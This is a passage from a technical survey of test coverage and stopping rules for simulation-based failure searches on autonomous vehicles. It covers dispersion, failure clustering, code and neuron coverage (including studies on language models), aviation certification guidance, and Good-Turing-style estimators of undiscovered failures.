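No set of n runs can have a dispersion below 1/(n + 1), because the runs cut the range of any one parameter into n + 1 intervals, and for at least one interval the corresponding slice of the space holds at least 1/(n + 1) of the total. Guaranteeing a hit on B through dispersion therefore takes at least 10,000 runs, and probably many more.

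In the lock-in example, the 350 or so runs with x1 below 0.7 leave an empty box with a volume of at least 0.7/351, or about 0.002. That is about 20 times the volume of B, and further runs at A's edge will not shrink the box.

Some definitions of dispersion use the largest empty ball instead of the largest empty box. Balls suit the running example badly because B spans the full range of four parameters, while the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.05. Ruling out every empty ball of that size in eight dimensions takes at least 6 billion runs. With boxes, a thin failure region that runs diagonally through the space can lie entirely between the runs even when dispersion is low, because it contains no large box.

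Discrepancy measures how unevenly the runs are spread. For every possible box, the tester compares the share of runs inside it with its volume:

discrepancy = largest value of |share of runs in the box − volume of the box|

In the lock-in example, the box of all scenarios with x1 below 0.7 has a volume of 0.7 but contains only 3.5% of the runs, so the discrepancy is at least 0.665, which is a clear warning. But discrepancy is too coarse to show that a small pocket has no runs. With 10,000 uniform runs, the share that falls in any given half of the space typically varies by half a percentage point through chance, which is 50 times the volume of B.

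### How Paracosm combined the two kinds of coverage

Some parameters, such as the number of lanes, have only a few possible values, while others, such as fog density, vary continuously. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a framework for testing automated driving in simulation, defines a coverage measure for both. A set of tests is (k, ε)-covering if, for any k discrete parameters, it includes every combination of their values, and the continuous parameters have a dispersion of at most ε. Paracosm draws discrete values at random and takes continuous values from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random points do.

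In one study, a neural network drove a car towards a pedestrian who stepped into the road. The tests varied the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian started to cross. Each search strategy ran 100 tests. Four spread their first 85 tests across the range of these two variables, then used the last 15 to search near the fastest collisions or the nearest misses.

| Strategy | Dispersion | Tests that failed | Fastest collision (m/s) |
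|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.092 | 7% | 10.5 |
| Halton | 0.041 | 10% | 11.3 |
| Random, then search near fast collisions | 0.109 | 13% | 11.1 |
| Halton, then search near fast collisions | 0.043 | 20% | 11.9 |
| Random, then search near misses | 0.126 | 13% | 10.5 |
| Halton, then search near misses | 0.043 | 13% | 11.4 |

The Halton sequence more than halved the dispersion, but it produced only three more failures than random sampling, a difference that could be chance. Searching near fast collisions increased the failures from 10 to 20 and left dispersion almost unchanged. The additional failures were close to ones the tests had already found, so they provided no evidence about the rest of the space.

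A second study, of one car following another, shows a gap in the combined measure. It had eight combinations of lane number and car colour, three continuous parameters and 100 tests, and Majumdar and colleagues report a dispersion of 0.043. At least one of the eight combinations had 12 tests or fewer, which leaves an empty box of at least 1/13, or 0.077, within that combination, so the reported figure must describe all 100 tests pooled. A failure that occurs only with a blue car and a narrow range of speeds could lie in an empty box much larger than 0.043.

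### Measuring the volume around known failures

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed failure mode coverage in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*. The tester draws a ball of fixed radius around every failing run and measures the total volume inside the balls, counting overlaps once. A new failure adds a whole ball's volume if it is far from the others, but little if it is next to a known one.

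Wang and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 to compare sampling methods on a vehicle merging onto a highway. They built a reference from 10,000 or 20,000 uniform runs and gave each method 400 runs. In three set-ups with two or three continuous parameters each, their adaptive search reached 78%, 69% and 44% of the reference volume, compared with 17%, 17% and 0% for uniform sampling.

The share of the reference volume that a method reaches does not show how many failure regions it hit. In one set-up with three separate regions, simulated annealing, a form of local search, reached 22% of the reference volume and hit one region, while subset simulation reached 52% and hit all three. A tester who had only the 52% figure could not tell whether the missing 48% was an undiscovered region or the edges of known ones.

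With eight parameters, the measure is even less informative. A ball of radius 0.05 fills less than a billionth of the space, and two failures in region A are usually far apart in the six parameters that don't matter there. Their balls rarely overlap, so failure mode coverage amounts to counting failures, and 20 failures in A score about the same as 19 in A and one in B.

### Comparing failures with a reference set

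Delecki and colleagues measured how many reference failures each method covered. They drew a neighbourhood around each reference failure, reaching to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the reference set, and counted the failure as covered if at least one of the method's failures lay inside. They also measured density, the average number of neighbourhoods that contain each of the method's samples, divided by five. Density is high when the samples lie where real failures are common, and it can exceed 1.

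A method can do well on density and badly on coverage. On the F-16 autopilot, the cross-entropy method had an average density of 0.74 and a coverage of 0.34. It mostly produced realistic failures but missed about two thirds of the reference set. The diffusion model scored 0.89 on density and 0.98 on coverage.

Both measures depend on the reference set. Collecting 1,000 failures in the running example by uniform sampling takes about 25,000 runs. On average, only 2.5 of those failures lie in B, and there is an 8% chance that none does. If two or three do, each has fewer than five neighbours in B, so its neighbourhood reaches region A. A search that found only A could then have a failure inside that neighbourhood and be counted as covering B. The tester can avoid this by sorting the reference failures into regions and calculating coverage for each one separately.

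### Counting distinct failures

Most reports of diversity count failures after removing near-duplicates or grouping similar ones. The result depends on how similar two failures must be to count as one. Suppose a vehicle fails with an obstacle at 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.90 along its route, and the tester groups neighbouring failures closer together than a threshold. A threshold of 0.10 gives three groups, while a threshold of 0.25 gives two.

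| Threshold | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

There is no natural threshold for counting two tests as similar. The 2024 UAV Testing Competition compared drones' flight paths with dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for differences in timing. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) counted two tests as similar if this distance was below 75, a value they chose to match the competition's data.

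*Dynasto* used human judgement to set its thresholds. To remove duplicates, it compared the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before a collision, with a threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-picked scenarios. To group the remaining failures, it described each one as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and counted how many events had to change to turn one sequence into another. The researchers tuned this grouping to match about 100 scenarios that they had sorted into seven groups. They avoided several common clustering methods because their results can change greatly with the settings.

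Failures that look different can still share one cause. Suppose a single fault produces every failure in region A, and a search finds 20 of them at random. They all have high values of x1 and x2 but can have any values of the other six parameters, so two of them are on average 0.98 apart, compared with 1.13 for two random scenarios. With a threshold of 0.2, the tester will almost always count 20 distinct failures. If the developers correct the fault and all 20 scenarios then pass, the tester knows that the failures shared that cause.

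Real tools also produce repeated failures. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 scenarios generated by the tool DoppelTest, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of these accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the car's decisions. A failure count can also include accidents that the tested vehicle did not cause. A manual analysis of 192 accidents from AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other simulated vehicles.

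Measures based on the distance between failures need no threshold, but they can give a higher score to failures that cover less of the parameter space. Suppose one parameter runs from 0 to 1. If half the failures lie at 0 and half at 1, the average squared distance between two of them is 0.5. If the failures are spread evenly over the whole range, it is only 0.17.

### Whether more coverage or diversity goes with more failures

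In several recent driving studies, the most productive search also found the most varied failures. *Dynasto* found 60% to 70% more valid failures than its reinforcement-learning stage alone, and up to 70% more failure clusters than the methods it was compared with. *SimFusion* found failures faster than its competitors and also scored higher on failure diversity in most cases. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that their tool found 98.4 different violations on average, against 42.4 for the best competing tool. It also covered more of the cause-and-effect relationships between scenarios, driving commands and violations, scoring 12.9 against 6.8.

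Part of this link arises because a larger sample of failures tends to include more types. If there are 12 equally common types of failure, ten random failures will include 7.0 types on average and 20 will include 9.9. A search that finds more failures with the same mix of types will therefore seem more diverse. For a fair comparison, the tester can draw random samples of the same size from each search's failures and count the types in each sample.

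Shrinah and colleagues report the 2025 drone competition scores of seven tools on three missions. On each mission, a tool's rank for failures was at most weakly correlated with its rank for diversity, with coefficients between −0.21 and 0.21. The diversity scores cover all submitted tests, including those that passed. One tool had the most diverse tests on two of the missions, but it submitted only five tests for one and six for the other, and only one test in each set brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

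In the 2026 comparison of four tools, the one with the most varied flight paths ranked last for failures on two missions and third on the other. Shrinah and colleagues' own tool had the most varied obstacle layouts on every mission but ranked third or fourth for variety of flight paths, so large changes to the scenario do not necessarily change what the vehicle does.

These studies compare whole tools, which differ in much more than coverage, so they do not show that raising a given tool's coverage would make it find more failures. *WM-Cov* (2026), a set of measures for driving simulation, reports coverage and failures separately because a high failure count may come from one narrow type of failure.

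### Which measures can reveal a gap

A tester knows the full range of every parameter before the first run, and can therefore use measures of scenario coverage to find areas the search missed. Measures calculated only from known failures can't identify these areas, because no failures have been found there.

| Measure | Gap it can reveal | What a good score still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| t-way coverage | Combinations of t parameters without a run | Failures that need more than t parameters or fill only part of a bin |
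| Dispersion | The largest untested box | Smaller regions and thin diagonal ones |
| Discrepancy | Large areas with too few runs | Small untested regions |
| Failure mode coverage, density and coverage against a reference set | Reference failures that the search missed | Regions missing from the reference set |
| Failure mode coverage without a reference, number of clusters, distance between failures | None | Every region without a known failure |

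When a coverage measure shows a gap, the tester can sample there directly. In the lock-in example, 10,000 uniform runs with x1 below 0.7 would have a 76% chance of hitting pocket B.

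## What code coverage and neuron coverage can show

Besides scenario coverage, a tester with access to the vehicle's software can measure structural coverage, which is how much of the software the runs exercised. The tester can record it during a search without extra runs, and any part that no run has exercised is a good place to look for missed failures. High coverage is much less informative, especially if the software contains a neural network.

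### Coverage of conventional code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executed. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produced, and is complete when every decision has been both true and false. For decisions that combine several conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires a pair of tests for each condition in which only that condition changes and the decision's outcome changes with it.

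Suppose an underwater vehicle should surface if it has lost its position fix and either its battery is low or it has a leak.

| Test | Position lost | Battery low | Leak | Vehicle should surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 alone give full branch coverage. If the program confused "leak" with "no leak", both would still pass, but test 3 would fail. The four tests together satisfy MC/DC. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the position fix, tests 1 and 3 only in the battery, and tests 3 and 4 only in the leak. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests for MC/DC and 1,024 for every combination.

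The avionics software standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, branch coverage at Level B, and statement coverage at Level C. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to see whether the tests exercised all the code. They have to find out why any branch was left uncovered. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may be impossible to reach, or it may serve another configuration of the aircraft.

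Branch coverage would have exposed the failing band in the earlier battery example, where the programmers forgot estimated ranges between 4.2 and 4.5 kilometres and all eleven runs passed. Suppose the code first checks whether the range is above 4.5 and, if not, whether it is below 4.2. The runs covered both outcomes of the first check but only the true outcome of the second, so they covered three of the four branch outcomes. The missing outcome occurs almost only in the failing band. Statement coverage was 100%, because the forgotten case contains no statements.

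Coverage can't reveal a fault in code that every run executes. The Patriot battery's software ran the same clock calculation in the first hour after a restart as in the hundredth, so even a short test would have covered the faulty code.

### Measures for neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and nearly all of it executes on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% structural coverage. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which come from training and don't appear in the code as branches.

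*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. It counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of all neurons

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, review the measures that followed.

- DeepGauge (2018) introduced k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Its boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons below or above that range, and strong activation coverage counts only the upper side.
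- Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC. It looks for two tests in which one neuron changes sign, the others in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign as well. Checking this means comparing every pair of tests, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 tests, and Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments because of the cost.
- Surprise adequacy (2019) measures how unusual a test's pattern of neuron outputs is compared with the patterns from the training data. Surprise coverage divides the range of these values into buckets and counts the buckets that contain a test.
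- Neural coverage, or NLC (2023), measures how widely the neurons in each layer vary, and how strongly they vary together, over all the tests. For a layer of m neurons, it is the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons, divided by m². The total is the sum over all layers.

NLC avoids thresholds, but it lacks some basic properties of a coverage measure. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose output is +10 in one test and −10 in another, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the tests at ±10 come first and 62.5 if those at ±5 do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled one set of test images, the value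 varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't tell how much remains to be covered.

### Full neuron coverage with an untested failure

A network with three neurons is enough to show how full neuron coverage can miss a failure region. Suppose it sets the vehicle's speed from x1, the strength of the current, and x2, the density of obstacles, both between 0 and 1. Its neurons are rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

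h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h3 = max(0, x2 − x1)

speed = 0.5 × h1 − 0.5 × h2 − 0.5 × h3

The speed always equals the smaller of x1 and x2. If the vehicle fails whenever the speed exceeds 0.8, it fails exactly where x1 and x2 both exceed 0.8, which is region A in the running example.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | pass |
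| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | fail |

The two passing tests give 100% neuron coverage, even with a threshold of 0.75, but leave region A untested. The failing test activates only h1, which both passing tests already activate, so a search for higher neuron coverage would not favor it.

A finer measure does better here. Suppose the training data covered the whole input space, so that h1 ranged from 0 to 2 and the other two neurons from 0 to 1. If each neuron's range is divided into ten sections, passing tests can reach at most 29 of the 30 sections. Only inputs inside region A can reach the remaining section, where h1 is above 1.8.

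But this depends on where the failure lies. Suppose high speeds are harmless and the network gives a wrong speed only where x1 and x2 are both between 0.4 and 0.5. Eighteen well-chosen tests can then cover all 30 sections without finding the failure, because k-multisection coverage checks the neurons one at a time and each neuron's output in the failing box also occurs elsewhere.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

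The first studies of neuron coverage were optimistic. *DeepXplore* reported that the 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. Since even the full test set left some neurons uncovered, it seemed that neuron coverage could distinguish thorough tests from superficial ones.

Researchers soon began to doubt neuron coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage-guided tools found faults mainly because they searched for inputs that fool the network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests using a method that rewarded more varied neuron activity. Kim and colleagues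 summarise the result as showing that raising coverage could make the inputs less natural, and that higher coverage could go with fewer detected faults.

Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested language models, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with noise that left the model's answer unchanged and one with a small change that made the model answer incorrectly. If coverage tracks faults, adding the failing inputs should raise it clearly more than adding the noisy ones. The table gives the average rise for decoder-only models such as Llama.

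| Measure | Rise from harmless noise (percentage points) | Rise from failing inputs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Boundary coverage rose sharply in both cases, so it responded mainly to unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the model got them wrong. Neuron coverage with a high threshold separated the two sets best, but only in this type of model; in the others, the difference was 0.2 percentage points. Ren and colleagues give the average difference over all measures and models as 0.32% in one place and 0.28% in another, but the figures in their results table average 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to use them to judge whether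 a test set contains failures.

The threshold affects neuron coverage far more than the failures do. The same 5,000 correctly classified inputs covered 97% of Llama's neurons with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75. In BERT, they covered every neuron at the lowest threshold, so adding failing inputs could not raise coverage.

Most of these experiments count only deliberately altered inputs as faults. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should also test coverage measures on developers' mistakes, such as errors in the model's code or training settings. They created 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images, altered to lie closer to the classifier's decision boundaries without changing its answers, exposed 46. NLC's inventors had treated images altered in this way as weak tests because they caused no errors.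 The experiment suggests that such images can find about as many faults as ordinary ones, although the difference of two could easily be chance.

### Flagging inputs unlike the training data

An internal measure that rises when inputs are unfamiliar can help a tester choose which runs to examine or repeat, even if it doesn't predict failures. Ren and colleagues' results support this use. In 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model, coverage was higher for test sets spread over a wider range of inputs, and in 30 of 33 it was higher for sets with a more even mix of categories. When they used coverage to guide the generation of new tests, the number of failing inputs rose slightly, by 4.56% according to their abstract and 3.35% according to their introduction.

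Suppose the three-neuron network's training data never included a scenario with x1 + x2 above 1.8. Any run above that value pushes h1 beyond its training range, so boundary coverage flags it. These runs make up exactly half of region A. In the other half, h1 stays within its training range, so boundary coverage doesn't flag those runs.

In an adaptive search, the tester can log how far each run pushed the network's neurons beyond their training ranges. Scenarios with large values are good starting points for further runs, even if the vehicle passed. This works before the search has found any failures, because the measure needs only the training data. But it can't lead the search to failures where the neurons stay within their training ranges, such as those caused by wrong answers in the training data.

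Coverage can also describe the inputs. Kim and colleagues mention a method that compresses inputs into a few features and counts which combinations of those features the tests include, much like t-way coverage of scenario parameters. They report that this kind of coverage correlates strongly with fault detection.

### What certification guidance asks for instead

Aviation regulators have moved from coverage of the network's internals to coverage of its operating conditions. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which the component is meant to work. It asks applicants to show that

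- tests cover every requirement for the component;
- the test data cover the whole operational design domain;
- the performance evaluation covers all pairs of the domain's parameters;
- the model remains stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain;
- tests of robustness include edge cases, inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to mislead the model.

The code that runs the trained model still has to meet the usual software standards. Coverage of parameter pairs is a weak requirement for a failure search, because a set of tests can meet it and still very likely miss a pocket like B.

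The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. Applicants then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function with a low safety classification.

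SAE International and EUROCAE are still preparing a joint international standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only functions up to Level C. It therefore excludes Levels A and B, where conventional code needs branch coverage or MC/DC. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year. In June, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations.

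The US Defense Department's guidebook for autonomous systems lists outlier searches and boundary tests that military testers can use. These methods examine the vehicle's behaviour and don't depend on how many neurons a test activates.

### Using coverage in a failure search

Low coverage is evidence of a gap in testing, but high coverage is only weak evidence that there is no gap.

For conventional code, the tester should list every branch that no run has executed and look for a scenario in the search space that would reach it. If there is one, the search should run it and others nearby. If not, the tester should find out whether the branch can never run or whether the chosen parameters and ranges exclude the scenarios that would reach it. For example, if no scenario includes a GPS failure, the code that handles a lost signal stays uncovered however many runs the search makes.

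For a neural network, the tester should choose the measure and threshold before the search and measure the coverage of a few hundred ordinary runs. If it is already nearly 100%, the measure is too coarse to show a gap. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool, DNNCov, that calculates several of these measures, so comparing them takes little extra work. The tester can aim further runs at any sections or buckets that ordinary runs leave empty, but filling them all doesn't justify doing fewer uniform runs.

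## Deciding when to stop

Testers commonly stop a search when it no longer finds new failure regions, for example after 1,000 runs in a row without one. This plateau rule is simple to apply, but a search in lock-in meets it as easily as a search that has found every region.

In the lock-in example, the search made 500 uniform runs and then sampled only the edge of region A. On average it first hits A at run 25, so if it misses pocket B, the rule stops it at about run 1,025, after 1,000 runs without a new region. Only the 500 uniform runs could have hit B, and their chance of hitting it was 5%. Requiring 5,000 runs without a new region leaves that chance at 5%, because all the extra runs sample A's edge. Even if every run were uniform, 1,000 runs in a row would miss B 90% of the time.

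A long stretch without a new worst outcome is also weak evidence that no worse one exists. In r independent runs from the same distribution, each run is equally likely to have the worst outcome (the smallest safety margin), so the last run sets a new record with a probability of at most 1/r. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026) applies this argument to a clustering method that analysts restart many times. If r runs have not reached the worst possible outcome, the total must exceed 2.7 times r before the analyst can expect one more record. After 5,000 runs, this would take about 8,600 more.

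### WM-Cov's stopping tests

*WM-Cov*, published in August 2026, develops the plateau rule for driving simulators in which a generative model creates the traffic and camera images. Testing may stop when three quantities stay below limits set by the tester over a window of recent runs:

- the growth in coverage, counting only bins that a valid run has filled;
- the number of new valid failure modes;
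- the width of the uncertainty interval for the failure probability.

The share of simulator artefacts must also stay below a threshold, and no required bin may still have a gap.

*WM-Cov* screens every run before counting it. If a car makes an emergency stop because the simulated map has a disconnected road, the run is an artefact. If the tester asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produced a daytime scene without pedestrians, the run does not count towards the requested bin. Repeats of the same failure count as one failure mode. Of 1,219 events taken from simulator logs, 690 were artefacts and 230 were valid failures. Without screening, a tester could mistake simulator errors for new failure modes and keep testing, or treat a bin as covered when it contains only artefacts.

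In a demonstration, the rule stopped after 66 runs, none of them artefacts. Selecting runs for coverage alone took 109 runs and included some artefacts. However, the runs came from a pool that the researchers had built to resemble a generator's output, and they do not mention the interval width when describing the rule used there. In a separate check of 141 runs, labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreements over duplicates, which directly affect the count of new failure modes.

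The locked-in search could pass all three tests. *WM-Cov* measures coverage of single features and pairs of features, and the first 500 uniform runs fill about 99% of the parameter pairs in the running example. No new failure mode appears at A's edge. After 10,000 runs, the usual 95% interval for the share of failing runs is at most 2 percentage points wide. Even with uniform runs, B adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. Estimating the rate that precisely takes about 15 million runs and still wouldn't show that a second region exists. The requirement about gaps would help only if the tester had listed combinations of four parameters as required bins.

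### Estimating what remains from rare finds

Good-Turing estimation uses the kinds of outcome that have occurred only once. It estimates the discovery probability, which is the probability that the next run shows something of a kind not seen before. Suppose a tester makes n independent runs from one distribution and sets one of them aside. That run shows something new compared with the others only if its kind occurred exactly once in the whole sample. If f1 kinds occurred once, this is true of f1 of the n runs, so

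discovery probability ≈ f1 / n

If kind i has probability p_i, the expected value of f1/n is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all kinds. This sum is the expected discovery probability after n − 1 runs, which is slightly higher than the value after n runs, so f1/n is a little too high on average.

Chao1 estimates the total number of kinds from a single sample, whereas capture-recapture needs two. If the sample contains S kinds, of which f1 occurred once and f2 occurred twice, the estimate is

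total kinds ≈ S + f1² / (2 × f2)

The second term comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are the sums over all kinds i of (1 − p_i)^n, n p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1) and n(n − 1)/2 × p_i²(1 − p_i)^(n−2). The inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is at least (n − 1)/n times the square of the expected f1 divided by twice the expected f2. Chao1 therefore estimates a lower bound on the total number of kinds.

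Suppose 1,000 uniform runs hit five failure regions 30, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two regions were hit once (f1 = 2) and one was hit twice (f2 = 1), so the estimated discovery probability is 0.2% and the estimated total is seven regions. If the next run hits one of the two regions that had a single hit, f1 falls to 1 and f2 rises to 2, which lowers the estimates to 0.1% and 5.25 regions.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, October 2026) addresses this sensitivity in small samples. In its example, 15 answers from a language model fall into six meanings, three of which occur once and two twice. Another 21 meanings, each with a probability of 1%, are unseen. Good-Turing gives a 20% chance of a new meaning, close to the true 21%, but Chao1 gives only 2.25 unseen meanings. The paper's correction moves the Good-Turing estimate towards 50%, and does so more strongly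 when single occurrences make up more of the sample. In the example, it raises the estimate to 20.4%. Across 360 experiments, the corrected estimates were more stable in small samples with many rare kinds. But the correction leaves an estimate of zero at zero, so it does not help a tester who has seen no region exactly once.

This is the most likely situation in the running example. After 5,000 uniform runs, about 200 have hit A, and the estimate depends on the number of hits in B.

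| Hits in pocket B | Chance | Good-Turing estimate | True discovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 5,000 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 0 | 0 |

The Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly right on average, since both columns average about 6 in 100,000. But in any single search, it is zero when B is undiscovered and positive when the search has hit B once and nothing remains to be found.

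A tester who has seen no sign of another region therefore needs an upper bound on the volume of any region still unfound. By the hitting formula, n uniform runs have about a 5% chance of missing a region of volume 3/n. For 5,000 runs, the 95% upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.0006, which is six times the volume of B.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose f1/n itself as a conservative bound for deciding when to release software. They treat each report from a beta tester as a draw from the user population and each defect as a kind. The bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true value 0.277, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. In the running example with 5,000 runs,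 it does so in 39%. They also stress that the probability applies only to whatever generated the sample, whether users or a test program. Similarly, a figure from uniform runs describes random scenarios, which may differ from real missions.

### Repeated local searches

Some searches start a local optimiser from many random scenarios and follow the safety margin down to a local minimum from each. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, a report from 1985, estimate how many minima exist from the number of starts n and the number of distinct minima w. They assume in advance that every possible number of minima is equally likely, and so is every way of dividing the starting points among them. Bayes' theorem then gives

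expected number of minima = w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

With 5 minima found in 50 starts, the estimated total is 5 × 49 / 43, or 5.7. Their simplest rule stops the search when the estimate rounds to the number already found. Stopping takes 68 starts with five minima found, 233 with ten and only 8 with one.

If n starts have found w minima, the same model gives w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)) as the probability that the next start finds a new one, or 1.2% for 5 minima in 50 starts. Boender and Rinnooy Kan use this probability to decide when to stop. If missing a minimum is as bad as running c further starts, the tester continues while the probability is above 1/c. On the hardest of their seven test functions, which had ten minima, only the strictest of four such rules continued long enough to find a minimum that the others missed. It then ran about twice as long as necessary.

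The formulas don't account for how often each minimum turned up. If 46 of the 50 starts led to one minimum and the other four each led to a different one, Good-Turing gives an 8% chance that the next start finds a new minimum, while the formulas give 1.2%. The prior can also make the rule stop far too early. Suppose the optimiser in the running example reaches pocket B only from the surrounding zone where the margin shrinks, which fills 0.81% of the space, and reaches region A from everywhere else. There is then a 94% chance that eight starts all lead to A, in which case the rule stops without finding B. The number of minima can also differ from the number of failure regions, because one region can contain several minima and the vehicle may pass at some minima.

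### Adaptive bias

These estimators require every run to come from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results. An adaptive search breaks this condition, and the resulting error is called adaptive bias. Most research on this bias concerns fuzz testing.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. It treats each test input as an animal and each program path or error as a species. Many fuzzers are adaptive, meaning that they keep inputs that reach new code and make small changes to them. Böhme ran such a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimators' bias was still fairly low and decreased as the number of inputs grew.

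In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. The estimates are too low because the probability of finding a particular error rises during adaptive fuzzing, while Good-Turing averages over the whole history. Suppose that after 9,900 inputs a fuzzer finds one from which 1 in 100 variants reaches new code. After trying 100 of those variants, it has probably reached about one new piece of code. Good-Turing then puts the probability that the next input reaches new code at 1/10,000, when it is actually 1/100.

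Adaptive failure search can also remove the single hits that the Good-Turing estimate is based on. If one of the first 500 runs hits B, the program detects a boundary and places more runs there. B soon has dozens of hits, and f1 falls to zero even if other pockets remain undiscovered.

For a locked-in search, an estimate of zero can be correct for its next run, which will land on A's edge again, even though a random scenario still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in B. The estimate can also be too high if a search is good at finding tiny pockets. Twenty pockets hit once each in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 2%, although together they might fill only a millionth of the space. A tester therefore cannot correct the estimate with a fixed safety factor.

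### Newer estimators for code coverage

Fuzzing researchers usually count pieces of code as kinds, so they can calculate a discovery probability before finding any bug. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches Good-Turing for this purpose. But one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, which distorts the estimate. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces of code reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. The paper's estimator instead counts the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100.

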